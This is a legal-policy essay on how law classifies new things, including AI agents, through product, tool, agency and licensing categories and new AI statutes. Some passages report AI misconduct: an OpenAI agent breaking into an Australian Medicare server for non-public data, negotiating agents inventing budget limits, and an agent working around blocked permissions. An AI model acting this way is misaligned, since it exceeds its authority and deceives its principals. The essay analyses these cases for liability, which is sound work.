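| AquAdvantage salmon as a drug | 1989 | 2009 (20) | 2015 (26) | 2015 (26) | Stretching |
| Engineered organisms in Europe | 1983 | 1988 (5) | 1990 (7) | 1990 (7) | New category |
| Gene-edited plants in the EU | 2012 | 2018 (6) | 2018 (6) | Open | Stretching, then intermediate categories |
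| Tokens as securities in the US | 2009 | 2017 (8) | 2020 (11) | Open | Stretching |
| Ride-hailing as a transport service in California | 2010 | 2010 (0) | 2013 (3) | 2013 (3) | Stretching, then a new category |
| App drivers as employees in California | 2010 | 2015 (5) | 2020 (10) | 2020 (10) | Stretching, then an intermediate category |
| Uber drivers as "workers" in Britain | 2012 | 2016 (4) | 2016 (4) | 2021 (9) | Stretching of an existing intermediate category |
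| **Median** | | 5.5 | 8.5 | 15 (eight disputes) | |
| **Range** | | 0 to 20 | 3 to 26 | 3 to 169 | |

Scientists produced the first engineered plants in 1983, and the European Commission proposed its GMO directive in 1988. In 2010, within months of Uber's launch, Californian regulators sent the company a notice to stop operating, but it carried on. In 2015 the state's labour commissioner found that one Uber driver was an employee.

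### Counting the years

Wyoming created the LLC in 1977. The IRS gave its first view in a private letter after 3 years (1980), published a ruling that everyone could rely on after 11 (1988), and let businesses choose their own tax category after 20 (1997).

The figure for corporate citizenship depends much more on the start and end dates chosen. The first decision, *Deveaux*, came in 1809, 20 years after the Judiciary Act of 1789. The Supreme Court called a corporation a citizen in 1844, 35 years after *Deveaux*. Congress wrote its own lasting rule in 1958, 169 years after the Act and 149 years after *Deveaux*.

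In 1930, the rule on corporate citizenship dating from 1844 still looked settled. According to the extracts in Oxford University Press's *Hertz v. Friend* (2013), the Supreme Court made clear in 1928 that a company's citizenship depended almost entirely on where it had incorporated. Congress changed that in 1958, but its statute left judges to work out where a company mainly does business. They disagreed until 2010, when the Supreme Court settled on the company's "nerve center", normally its headquarters. SCOTUSblog's *Identifying corporate "nerve centers"* notes that many companies had until then counted as Californian because California is so big that their largest operations were there.

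The median of 15 years for a lasting rule is too low, because it leaves out the four disputes that are still open. The oldest of these, over American crops, has run for 43 years. If we include all twelve disputes, the median is between 15.5 and 23 years, depending on how long the open ones last.

The start dates are also debatable. Corporations are older than the United States, so the counts for the two corporation rows start with a law rather than with the first corporation. Without those rows, the three medians fall to 5, 7 and 9.5 years. Starting the token count with XRP in 2012 instead of bitcoin would shorten it by three years, and starting the crop count with the first gene transfers of the early 1970s would lengthen it by about ten. Nobody could legally sell the salmon in the United States before the FDA approved it, so its count has to start in the laboratory.

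Differences of a few years between disputes therefore mean little. A safer conclusion is that a first official answer usually came within a decade, but that answer was a poor predictor of when the dispute would end.

### Who moves first

Agencies may tend to stretch an old category first, with legislatures creating a new one later. The twelve disputes support the first part of this pattern fairly well. An agency took the first position in seven of them and stretched an old category each time. Courts or tribunals went first in another four. Only the European Community started by proposing a new category.

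Lawmakers took over the whole question in only one of the seven disputes that began with an agency, the one over California's gig drivers. Voters there overruled the legislature within a year of its law taking effect. Congress has passed a labelling law for engineered food but has never replaced the plant-pest or animal-drug categories. It has settled the status of payment stablecoins but not of other tokens. Agencies made other changes themselves. The IRS replaced its own test for LLCs, and California's transport regulator created the category for ride-hailing companies in 2013.

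Stretching an old category may itself be part of the reason. Once an agency has found a category that more or less works, the companies that have adapted to it have an interest in keeping it, and the legislature has more urgent business. This would also fit Europe's different course on GMOs, where no central agency could act first.

### One thing, several categories

Classifying something separately for each legal purpose is the most consistent of the four patterns. It holds for LLCs, engineered maize, bitcoin and Uber's British drivers. The drivers are workers under employment law but self-employed under tax law, which has no worker status.

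The pattern arises partly because governments classify the same thing separately under tax, safety and employment statutes, so the results are unlikely to always match. Europe's GMO law comes closest to an exception, because one definition determines whether an organism needs approval, monitoring, tracing and a label. When the 2018 ruling held that gene-edited organisms met that definition, breeders became subject to all of those requirements at once.

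Having several categories causes real trouble only when two of them exclude each other, as the SEC's and the CFTC's did for tokens.

### What reopens a settlement

New technology sometimes reopens a classification that had seemed settled. Gene editing reopened Europe's exemption for mutagenesis and helped reopen America's plant-pest rules.

But at least five other reopenings had different causes. The spread of railway shareholders undid *Deveaux*, and companies' efforts to escape state courts led to the statute of 1958. Clever drafting made the IRS's four-factor test ineffective. The SEC changed its position on tokens after a presidential election, and California's voters changed the status of drivers after the companies campaigned for it. The federal rule on contractors has also kept changing, although the apps work much as they did before.

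So a change of government or a well-funded campaign is at least as likely to reopen a settled classification as a change in technology is. Agency positions seem the most vulnerable, because the next administration can withdraw them. But an agency also wrote the tax rules for LLCs, and those have lasted almost 30 years, probably because hardly anyone with money at stake wants them changed.

### Companies that set out to change the law

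*Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (Barry and Pollman, 2016) describes companies that enter a line of business knowing that the law is unclear or hostile, and make changing it a material part of their business plan. Tesla, for example, decided early on that it had to sell cars directly to customers, although many states required manufacturers to sell through independent dealers. It made far more progress in loosening those laws than larger carmakers had in decades of trying, though dealers blocked it in several states.

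These companies first start trading without asking permission, often arguing that lawmakers cannot have meant to ban a business that did not yet exist. Then they try to grow "too big to ban" before regulators respond. If regulators do respond, the companies mobilise their customers. When New York's mayor, Bill de Blasio, proposed limiting Uber's growth in 2015, the company offered free rides to a protest at City Hall and added a "de Blasio" button to its app that showed a 25-minute wait for a car. City Hall received more than 20,000 emails in five days, and the mayor dropped the plan, but the city capped the number of ride-hailing vehicles in 2018.

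Barry and Pollman add that such a company doesn't need a formal change in the law, because a credible promise not to enforce the old one is just as useful. This makes settlement time hard to measure, since a company may have the assurance it needs years before any official date. Uber operated in California for three years before the state gave it a category. Delay also strengthens the company's position. By the time Uber lost in the UK Supreme Court, it had so many British drivers that a ban was hardly a realistic option.

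A company that gets involved early can also shape the details of a new category. In 2017 five American states legalised small delivery robots after lobbying by Starship Technologies, an Estonia-based company that made them. *Future-Proofing Law* (Chander, 2017) finds similar wording and definitions in all five laws. Four of the states set weight limits of 80 or 90 pounds, and one Wisconsin legislator apparently arrived at 80 by doubling the weight of Starship's robot, which was about 40 pounds. Virginia set a limit of 50 pounds, which excluded a 70-pound competitor.

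In the twelve disputes, organised companies did better with legislators, regulators and voters than in court. An oil company's adviser designed the LLC, and ride-hailing firms obtained both of their categories in California. But Uber lost its court case in Britain, the railway lost in *Letson*, and four cryptocurrency groups failed to persuade a judge that Ooki DAO was not an association. The main exception is the Fourteenth Amendment dispute, in which judges gave corporations the status of persons without hearing argument on it.

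Money does not guarantee success with voters either. Barry and Pollman mention a group that spent more than $20 million on a failed ballot measure to legalise marijuana in Ohio and give its own backers the exclusive right to grow it for recreational use. The crypto industry has had similar trouble in the Senate.

### Early rules or informal warnings

A regulator that can expect years of argument has to decide how firmly to commit itself at the start. Wu (2011), in *Agency Threats*, defends informal warnings while an industry is changing quickly and the facts are unclear. An agency can use official speeches, warning letters or private meetings, for example, to tell companies what it may act against without making a binding rule. Wu worries that a formal rule is likely to last a long time, so writing one too early may make the agency's mistakes hard to undo. Doing nothing, however, would leave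 the public without a say at a critical time.

One of Wu's examples began in 2004, when Michael Powell, the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), gave a speech telling internet providers to let customers use the applications they wanted. The next year the FCC investigated Madison River, a small telephone company accused of blocking internet calls. Madison River agreed to pay $15,000 without admitting wrongdoing.

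Brito (2014), in *"Agency Threats" and the Rule of Law*, objects that Wu offers a false choice, because an agency that lacks facts can open an inquiry, hold workshops, or start making a rule and stop if it proves unnecessary. Brito also notes that Powell's instructions had no clear basis in law. In 2010, a court held that the FCC had lacked the authority to enforce similar principles against the cable company Comcast. Companies often obey a warning without challenging it in court, so an agency can get its way on a point it would have lost there.

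This danger is greater when an official has a political motive. *Jawbreaking and Counterboning* (Reid, 2026) examines threats by a later FCC chairman, Brendan Carr, against television broadcasters, which culminated in the temporary removal of the comedian Jimmy Kimmel's show. Reid considers the threats flagrantly unlawful but concludes that the law offered no easy remedy.

Cortez (2014), in *Regulating Disruptive Innovation*, accepts that warnings can be useful but thinks agencies rely on them for too long. The FDA took an informal approach to computerised medical devices in the late 1980s and was still relying on it 25 years later, although computing had changed completely. Cortez found that weak early positions like this tend to become fixed, and often change only after a tragedy. He recommends using warnings only briefly, as a step towards binding rules, and praises the FCC for replacing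 its speeches about the internet with a rule in 2010.

Later events weakened that example. A court struck down most of the 2010 rule in 2014. The FCC then moved broadband into a different legal category in 2015, moved it back in 2017 and tried to move it again in 2024, but an appeals court rejected that last change in January 2025. Binding rules did not settle the matter, because the parties disagreed about the goal as well as the facts.

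The history of engineered crops partly supports both Wu and Cortez. The FDA's 1992 food policy, under which companies consult the agency voluntarily, is the sort of provisional arrangement that Cortez warns about, and it is now 34 years old. But the USDA acted early with a binding rule, as his approach would suggest, and that rule also became hard to change. It tied regulation to the use of plant pests such as *Agrobacterium*. The agency took 33 years to replace it, and a judge restored the old rule four years later.

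Neither waiting nor acting early seems to prevent a bad classification from sticking. In both cases, nothing required the agency to reconsider. Cortez suggests experimenting with the timing of rules, which could help. If the 1987 rule had expired after ten years, the USDA would have had to defend its use of *Agrobacterium* in 1997, when engineered crops were just starting to spread across American farms.

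### The disputes that never happened

The table includes only cases that people disputed. These twelve are a poor sample of new things in general, because most new things come under existing law without dispute.

When people began making contracts by email and on websites in the 1990s, for example, courts mostly kept asking whether one side had made an offer and the other had accepted it. A New Hampshire court had taken the same view of the telegraph in 1869, reasoning that it made no difference whether someone wrote with an ordinary pen or with a copper wire a thousand miles long. Congress passed a law in 2000 mainly to confirm that a contract is not invalid merely because it is electronic. De Caria (2019), in *Old Is Sometimes Better*, concludes that online commerce left the key assumptions of contract law unchanged, and argues that anyone who wants a new category should have to prove that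 the old ones fail.

The best-known version of this argument is *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse* (Easterbrook, 1996), in which Frank Easterbrook, a federal appeals judge, compared studying internet law to taking a course on the law of the horse. Many cases involve people who buy horses, race them or get kicked by them, but a student who read only those cases would learn little about contracts or injuries. Easterbrook thought students should learn the general rules and then apply them to horses. He also thought that most behaviour online was "easy to classify under current property principles", and that lawyers' predictions about new technology were usually wrong.

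Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, makes a similar case about more recent technology and adds that early, specialised statutes tend to protect established companies. The delivery-robot laws are a good example.

Selection of this kind can badly distort the figures. Four of the twelve disputes, or one in three, led to a new or intermediate category. Suppose that over the same period existing categories covered another 88 new things without dispute. The rate among all new things would then be four in a hundred, and the typical settlement time would be close to zero. The number 88 is invented, and nobody knows the true one, because new things that cause no dispute leave few records. The table can therefore only suggest what tends to happen once a dispute has started, not how likely a new thing is to cause one.

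Cases where regulators blocked a new kind of business or exempted it from existing rules are also missing. Biber, Light and colleagues (2017), in *Regulating Business Innovation as Policy Disruption*, list these as two of a regulator's four options and call the exemption a "free pass". The other two, applying the old rules and writing new ones, correspond to stretching and new categories. A business that a regulator blocks at once may disappear before anyone can study it, and a free pass often attracts little attention. For example, the FDA quickly decided to leave the fluorescent aquarium fish alone, but took 26 years to decide on the salmon.

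Twelve cases is a very small sample, even of disputes, and the cases are not independent of one another. Four concern genetic engineering, three involve Uber, and all come from the United States, Britain or the European Union. Long and expensive disputes are also easier to find than short ones, which probably makes the medians too high.

Easterbrook's argument also has limits. Lessig replied in *The Law of the Horse* (1999) that hard cases online could teach lawyers something general about regulation, notably that software design can control people's behaviour much as a law does. Easterbrook himself allowed for exceptions. He complained that anyone could register a famous name as a web address, such as clinton96.org, which led to a satire of the president's re-election campaign, and he wanted clearer property rights in such names. Three years later Congress passed a statute against registering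 other people's trademarks in bad faith, so this narrow problem still needed its own rule even though old law had mostly absorbed the field.

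## How does existing law classify AI agents?

Anyone who sues over an AI agent's actions will mostly have to rely on legal categories that predate AI agents. The choice of category affects whom they can sue and what they must prove. An agent may also belong to several categories at once, as bitcoin does. Courts have so far dealt mainly with chatbots and screening software, which do less on their own than an agent does, so their rulings are only a partial guide.

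### A product

If a defective product injures someone, its maker is usually liable even if the maker took care. *The Phantom Agent*, by Gervais and Nay, recounts how American courts long refused to apply this rule, called strict liability, to software because they regarded it as information or a service. In 1991 a federal appeals court rejected a strict liability claim that readers of a mushroom guide had brought against its publisher after eating poisonous mushrooms. The court held that the ideas in a book are not a product. In 2020 another appeals court took a similar view of a program that helped New Jersey judges decide whether to release defendants before trial.

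In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued the company behind the Character.AI app after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, became intensely attached to one of its chatbots and killed himself in 2024. The company argued that the chatbot's words were protected speech. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway of the federal court in Orlando, Florida, let most of the claims go ahead. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in the conversations.

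That line is hard to draw for a chatbot, because its design affects people almost entirely through words. It should be easier for an agent that deletes files or moves money. But the ruling came from one trial judge on a motion to dismiss, and no jury heard the evidence. In January 2026 the company and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle with her and several other families on undisclosed terms.

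The European Union's Product Liability Directive of 2024 explicitly counts software as a product, including software that people use over the internet. Member states must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. The injured person must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but a court can order the company to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume the defect or the causal link once the injured person shows that it is likely.

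The directive also makes companies responsible for defects that arise later through updates or learning, while the product is under their control. But only individuals can claim compensation, and only for death, injury, damaged property and the loss of data they do not use for work. Someone whose agent buys non-refundable flights to the wrong city would have to rely on contract law instead.

New Jersey bill A5607 would classify chatbots as consumer products. *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard* (Giella, 2026) reports that providers would have a duty to ensure that using their chatbots "does not cause injury to a user". Providers, and businesses that offer customers a chatbot somebody else developed, could be liable even if they took all reasonable care. This looks stricter than ordinary product liability, which requires a defect.

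A state Assembly committee approved the bill five to one, with one abstention, on 19 October 2026. In mid-November it was waiting in a second committee, and neither chamber had voted on it. The Assembly also has a competing bill, A5090, which would impose penalties of $20,000 per violation on generative AI platforms that fail to prevent certain harmful conduct, but would excuse companies that had made reasonable efforts.

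### A tool that can make contracts

The E-SIGN Act, the American law of 2000 that confirmed the validity of electronic contracts, defines an "electronic agent" as a computer program or other automated means that someone uses to start an action or respond to a message "without review or action by an individual at the time". The Act treats such a program as a means by which a person acts. The program has no duties, so it is not an agent in the traditional legal sense.

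A contract made by an electronic agent is as valid as any other if the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The Act does not define when an action is attributable. Gervais and Nay argue that people supply the necessary intent when they decide to use the agent, and that its actions bind them if it stays within what they authorised.

This is simple for a program that orders more paper when an office has fewer than ten boxes left, but harder for an agent instructed to negotiate the best available terms. Gervais and Nay ran 100 simulated negotiations in which pairs of AI agents bargained over a software licence. The agents regularly bluffed, for example by inventing budget limits that were not in their instructions. A company could say that it never authorised the bluff, but human negotiators bluff too, and their employers generally cannot escape a deal by saying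 they wanted the negotiator to be more honest.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada tried to avoid responsibility for what its chatbot had told a customer. Jake Moffatt had asked the chatbot about fares for people travelling after a death in the family. It told him he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. According to another page on the airline's website, the discount could not be claimed after travel, and the airline refused to pay.

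Christopher Rivers, who decided the case for a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, took the airline to be suggesting that its chatbot was "a separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions. He called this "a remarkable submission". He found that the chatbot was part of the website, that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it. He awarded Moffatt C$650.88 plus interest and fees. The decision does not bind other courts, but there seems to be little reason to hold a company responsible for its web pages and not for the chatbot on them.

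Treating AI as a tool makes it fairly clear that whoever was using it should answer for it, but does not always make them liable. Moffatt had to show that the airline had been careless, and carelessness may be hard to prove if an agent does something nobody expected.

### An agent in the traditional sense

In law, an agent is someone who agrees to act for another person, called the principal, and under that person's control. A company's purchasing manager is an agent, for example. An agent can commit the principal to contracts, and must be loyal to the principal and follow the principal's instructions.

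The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential 2006 summary of American law, holds that a computer program cannot be an agent and describes programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". But *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) points out that the Restatement limits this statement to the present, and that legal scholars disagree about it.

*Mobley v. Workday* tests whether a software vendor can be its customers' legal agent. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs with companies that used Workday's screening software and got none of them. One rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied. Federal discrimination laws cover employers and their agents. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco let Mobley argue that Workday was the employers' agent because they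 had allegedly given it the task of rejecting candidates. In May 2025 she allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join his age discrimination claim. Workday denies discriminating.

The alleged agent in this case is the company Workday, not its software, so the ruling is compatible with the Restatement. The ruling matters in practice because a claimant may be able to sue the company that supplied the AI as well as the business that used it. Product law would not have helped Mobley, because a rejected job application is not the kind of injury it covers.

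Kolt uses agency law to identify what could go wrong with AI agents, but does not argue that courts should simply apply it to them. For example, a user might tell an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website without specifying which goods to sell or which sales tactics are acceptable. Human agents also receive vague instructions, and the law requires them to interpret these reasonably, keep the principal informed and put the principal's interests first.

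But the usual ways of getting agents to meet these duties depend on the agent being human. A commission motivates salespeople because they want money. An AI agent may not be motivated by money, and a developer who made it so would create the conflict of interest that the law is meant to prevent. Supervision is difficult when an agent works much faster than people can check. Other AI systems could check its work, but they may have the same faults. It is also unclear how a fine or a damaged reputation would deter software.

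Kolt would therefore divide liability among the companies and people who design, supply and use AI agents, according to each one's ability to prevent the harm and pay compensation. This would be sensible policy, but a court would have to compare the finances and technical knowledge of several defendants, which is much less predictable than determining who employed whom.

### An inventor, an author or a doctor

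Some legal categories, such as "inventor" in patent law, matter mainly for what they allow. Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist, applied for patents in several countries and named his AI system DABUS as the inventor. A US appeals court rejected his application in 2022 because the Patent Act requires an inventor to be an "individual", which the court read as a human being. The UK Supreme Court also ruled against him in 2023. An Australian judge accepted DABUS as an inventor in 2021, but five appeal judges unanimously overturned that decision in 2022.

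Thaler also tried to register the copyright in a picture that another of his systems had made. A federal appeals court in Washington held in 2025 that American copyright law requires a human author, and the Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal in March 2026. People can still patent inventions and copyright works that they made with AI, if their own contribution was large enough. The rulings also do not depend only on AI's lack of legal personhood. American companies are legal persons and still cannot be inventors, although copyright law treats a company as the author of what its employees write at work.

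Medical licensing is more flexible. Utah can agree to relax particular rules for an AI company for a limited time if the company accepts supervision. Under one such agreement, Doctronic's AI system renews prescriptions for common medicines. In October 2026 the state began a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health writes new prescriptions for acne. Becker's Hospital Review reported that a physician must approve each prescription for the first 100 patients, review those for the next 400 patients after the system issues them, and then check a weekly sample.

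A trainee doctor gains independence in much the same way. Utah, however, has changed the rules on who or what may prescribe without licensing either system as a doctor. That change does not settle what a patient would have to prove after a bad prescription. The patient might have to show that the system performed worse than a competent doctor, or that it was a defective product.

### Whose intent counts?

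Many legal claims depend on what somebody intended, which seems to be a problem when an AI agent does something no human had in mind. Gervais and Nay think the problem is smaller than it looks, because courts have never been able to observe intent directly.

Gervais and Nay cite *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), in which a Virginia man signed an agreement to sell his farm and later said he had been joking. The court enforced the sale because his words and behaviour would have convinced a reasonable person that he was serious. Criminal courts infer intent from what defendants did, and for more than a century they have also attributed employees' intent to companies. Gervais and Nay propose that courts treat an AI system's conduct as intentional when there is a good legal reason to, and hold the people or companies behind it responsible. Among other things, a court would consider how independently the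 system acted, how persistently it pursued a goal and whether its makers had designed it to win people's trust. The same conduct could count as intentional in a civil case but not in a criminal one.

Under one proposal, criminal liability would depend mostly on whether the people who released the system were reckless, meaning that they knew of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and went ahead anyway. To show what developers can be expected to know, the proposal includes an experiment in which an AI agent was given a programming task 50 times, with deliberate errors such as missing files and blocked permissions. The agent changed its methods but never its goal. This is reasonable evidence that agents look for ways around obstacles, but weaker evidence that a particular developer knew its agent might break the law to do so.

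The paper rejects the objection that attributing intent to software makes it a legal person in all but name. It argues that attribution gives the software no rights or property and leaves a human being or a company to pay. That seems right, since the law has long made owners pay for what their animals do without treating the animals as persons.

A stronger objection, from the philosopher Matthew Oliver, whom Kolt quotes, is that agency law can reduce a company's responsibility for an AI agent when the company gives it more freedom. Businesses usually answer for injuries caused by their employees but not by independent contractors, so a company could argue that its agent was too independent to resemble an employee. If courts accepted this, companies could reduce their liability by supervising their agents less. Gervais and Nay, by contrast, argue that the more freedom a principal gives an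 agent, the more responsibility the principal bears.

The comparison with agency also has a technical problem. An employer who pays for an employee's wrong is liable because the employee broke a legal duty, but software has no legal duties to break. Simon Chesterman, another scholar whom Kolt quotes, considers the comparison "actively unhelpful" for this reason.

Courts could avoid both problems. They could decide that software is never an independent contractor, since it has no business or insurance of its own. They could also hold principals liable for their own carelessness in choosing, training or supervising an agent, which the Restatement already allows. But judges would be making a new rule for AI in the first case and relying on ordinary negligence in the second. Gervais and Nay are probably right that courts do not need to make AI a legal person, but existing agency law settles less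 than they suggest.

### Example: the Medicare breach

On 19 June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages released to parliament. OpenAI was using the agent internally, without the safeguards its public models usually have. It had asked the agent to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body. It then got the Medicare server to carry out its instructions without a password, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

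After reviewing billions of agent runs, OpenAI had documented the breach internally by 12 August. It emailed Services Australia, which runs the site, on 10 September. The company said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patients' records or deleted data. It later apologised, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026).

The rest of this example is hypothetical. Suppose Services Australia sued OpenAI for the cost of investigating the breach and securing the website. The table applies the general principles behind each category, though an Australian court would have to follow the details of Australian law.

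| Category | OpenAI's role | What the agency would have to prove | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Maker | A defect caused a type of damage that product law covers | OpenAI had not sold or supplied this agent to anyone, and product law rarely covers a public body's costs |
| Tool | User | OpenAI was careless, and this caused a loss that the agency can recover | Most of the evidence is in OpenAI's hands, and courts often limit claims for purely financial loss |
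| Legal agent | Principal | The agent committed a legal wrong while doing its task | Software has no legal duties, and OpenAI could say it never authorised a break-in |
| Licensed professional | Holder of a special permission | OpenAI broke the conditions of the permission | OpenAI had no permission of this kind to break |

The rules on inventors and authors would not help, because they concern who owns what the agent produced.

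Services Australia would probably do best to treat the agent as a tool and argue that OpenAI was negligent. It could point to the missing safeguards and the nearly eight weeks that passed before OpenAI documented the breach. OpenAI could reply that the website already had a security flaw, which the agency would have had to fix anyway. That might defeat the claim for repairs, but it is a weaker defence against a claim for the cost of the investigation.

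If a court treated the software as a legal agent, the dispute would be about the limits of its task. Collecting health statistics was part of researching medical spending, but breaking into a server to do so was unlawful. Courts sometimes make employers pay for unlawful acts closely connected with an employee's job, so OpenAI could not win merely by showing that it had never asked for a break-in.

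OpenAI is the defendant in every row because it made the agent, ran it and chose its task. The category would matter more if different companies had done these things. Suppose a consultancy had hired the agent from OpenAI to do the same research. A claim under product law would be against OpenAI, while treating the agent as a tool would lead first to a claim against the consultancy. The reasoning in *Mobley* would not automatically add OpenAI as a defendant, because it relied on discrimination laws that expressly cover an employer's agents.

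A criminal case would be harder. The Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that an inquiry would examine whether prosecutors could charge OpenAI (*OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister*, Broadband Breakfast, 2026). Australia's Criminal Code makes it an offence to cause unauthorised access to restricted data, but the defendant must intend the access and know that it is unauthorised. To prove this against a company, a prosecutor can show that its board or senior managers authorised the offence, or that its corporate culture tolerated it. Nothing in the released documents suggests that anyone at OpenAI knew about the break-in when it happened. Proving recklessness, as Gervais and Nay suggest, would not be enough for this offence.

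A government review has since made 18 recommendations, including possible changes to criminal law for companies that fail to prevent harmful conduct, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Advances Planned AI Safety Regulator After Medicare Access Incident* (2026). Depending on how parliament wrote such an offence, a prosecutor might only have to show that the agent did something prohibited and that the company did not take adequate precautions. The court would then not need to decide whether the software was a tool or an agent, or whether anyone intended the breach.

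## What new legal categories have been written for AI?

The new legal categories already in force apply mostly to AI models and the companies that develop them. An agent is usually a model connected to tools that let it act, such as a web browser or a payment account, so these rules affect agents indirectly. A few American states have also passed laws that exclude AI from the existing category of "person". Delaware is considering a new category for companies that an AI agent manages.

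### Models above a computing threshold

Training an AI model takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations, and the European Union and California both use this number to decide which models need extra rules. It is a crude guide to danger, but models trained with more computation are usually more capable, and a developer can estimate the number before anyone knows what the finished model can do.

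The EU's AI Act has a class called *general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, meaning models that can do many kinds of task and are about as capable as the most advanced ones available. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer can try to show otherwise, and the European Commission can add models below the threshold.

California's law, SB 53, classifies companies. A *frontier developer* has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European figure. A *large frontier developer* also has annual revenue above $500 million.

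| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | April 2021 | January 2025 |
| Enacted | June 2024 | September 2025 |
| In application | Since 2 August 2025, with fines possible from 2 August 2026. Models already on sale in August 2025 have until August 2027 | Since 1 January 2026 |
| Main duties | Test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft | Report critical safety incidents and publish information about new models. Large developers must also publish a safety framework |
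| Largest fine | €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |

The AI Act took a little over three years, but the Commission's original proposal had no class for general-purpose models. Negotiators added one later and agreed on the computing threshold in December 2023. SB 53 took less than nine months, partly because California had already argued about a stricter bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024.

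Neither the AI Act nor SB 53 has a separate category for agents. The closest the AI Act comes is an annex that lists what the Commission should consider when it designates a general-purpose model as having systemic risk, including the model's "level of autonomy" and the tools it can use. SB 53 describes agents without using the word when it requires large developers to plan for the risk that a model acting without meaningful human oversight carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

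But SB 53 treats such a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A break-in like the one at Australia's Medicare website would probably fall well below these thresholds, so a developer would not have to report it to California.

These laws help governments learn about dangerous models, which they could not easily do by waiting for lawsuits. The laws do not determine who pays when an agent causes a loss. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. The laws also do not cover many businesses that will deploy agents. A small firm that builds a purchasing agent on someone else's model is not a frontier developer, and it generally has no duties under the EU's systemic-risk rules.

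### Laws that refuse AI legal personhood

In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" that would have to compensate for any damage they caused. The Commission never proposed this, and by 2020 the Parliament had come to oppose the idea.

At least three American states have ruled out legal personhood for AI by statute. Idaho denied personhood to AI, animals, inanimate objects and parts of the environment in 2022. North Dakota excluded AI from its general definition of "person" in 2023. Utah forbade government bodies in 2024 to grant or recognise the legal personhood of AI, land, bodies of water, plants, the weather and several other things. Legislators in Kentucky proposed a similar law in 2026.

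Utah passed its law while campaigners were seeking legal rights for the Great Salt Lake, and AI was not its main target. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 is more clearly about AI. It would declare AI systems non-sentient and bar them from owning property or serving as a company's director, officer or manager.

Under a law that denies software legal personhood, a company in Utah could not escape responsibility by claiming that its chatbot was a separate legal entity, as Air Canada appeared to do in *Moffatt*. But the airline lost without any such law, and courts elsewhere would probably reject the claim too. Judges must still decide whether the software is a product, a tool or something else, and a legislature can repeal the law as easily as it passed it.

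The laws in Idaho, North Dakota and Utah would not obviously stop an AI system from running a company, because the company, not the AI system, would be the legal person. Ohio's bill would stop this for the companies it covers, while Delaware's draft would allow it.

### Delaware's company with an AI manager

In July 2025 Delaware's governor, Matt Meyer, signed a resolution requiring the state's AI Commission to write a law for testing AI under supervision. Delaware News' *Delaware Launches Bold AI Sandbox Initiative* (2025) gave January 2026 as the deadline. The resulting draft bill, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), is dated 2 June and would create a new legal category, the *Artificial Intelligence Company* (AIC).

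An AIC would be a legal person separate from its owner, able to sue and be sued in its own name and to pursue any lawful purpose except banking. It would have exactly one owner, called the *member*, which could be a human being or a Delaware corporation, limited partnership, statutory trust or limited liability company. An AIC could not own another AIC, so nobody could set up a chain of AICs owned only by other AICs.

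The member would appoint an AI agent as the *manager*. The draft defines an AI agent as software that makes decisions and takes actions towards predetermined goals "without routine human supervision or intervention". The manager would run the business and keep a signed record of everything it did. If the company lost its manager, the member would have to run the business and appoint a new agent within 30 days.

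The draft makes the manager "an agent of the AIC" in the traditional legal sense, which the Restatement says a computer program cannot be. It also counts the AI agent as a "person" wherever it uses that word about the manager. This is purpose-by-purpose classification on a very small scale, since the software would be a person for a few rules about managing one kind of company. It would own nothing, and nobody could sue it.

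### The capital test

A company with no money is not much use to the people it harms. The draft therefore requires the member to keep the AIC *adequately capitalized*, which means that it must satisfy five conditions at once:

- It can stay in business.
- It has enough capital for the kind of business it does.
- It can pay its debts as they fall due.
- Its assets are worth more than its liabilities plus a minimum amount set by the Secretary of State.
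- It holds at least that minimum in cash or investments that it can quickly turn into cash.

The draft does not fix the minimum. Suppose it were $100,000, and an AIC had $150,000 in cash, $200,000 of stock and debts of $220,000. Its assets of $350,000 would exceed the required $320,000, and it would have enough cash. If a customer's claim then added $50,000 to its liabilities, the requirement would rise to $370,000, and the member would have to put in a little over $20,000.

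How much protection the test offers depends largely on the size of the minimum. $100,000 might be plenty for an agent that orders office supplies, but it would do little for the victims of an agent that brought down a hospital's computers. The second condition could require more from a riskier business, but somebody would have to judge how much capital is enough for a company with no track record. The draft allows an AIC to buy insurance but does not require it.

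### When would the owner have to pay?

Under the Delaware General Assembly's draft, the member would not normally owe the AIC's debts, but there are several exceptions, and the draft preserves some claims under other laws.

| Situation | Would the member be liable? |
|---|---|
| The agent breaks a contract while the AIC has enough capital | No |
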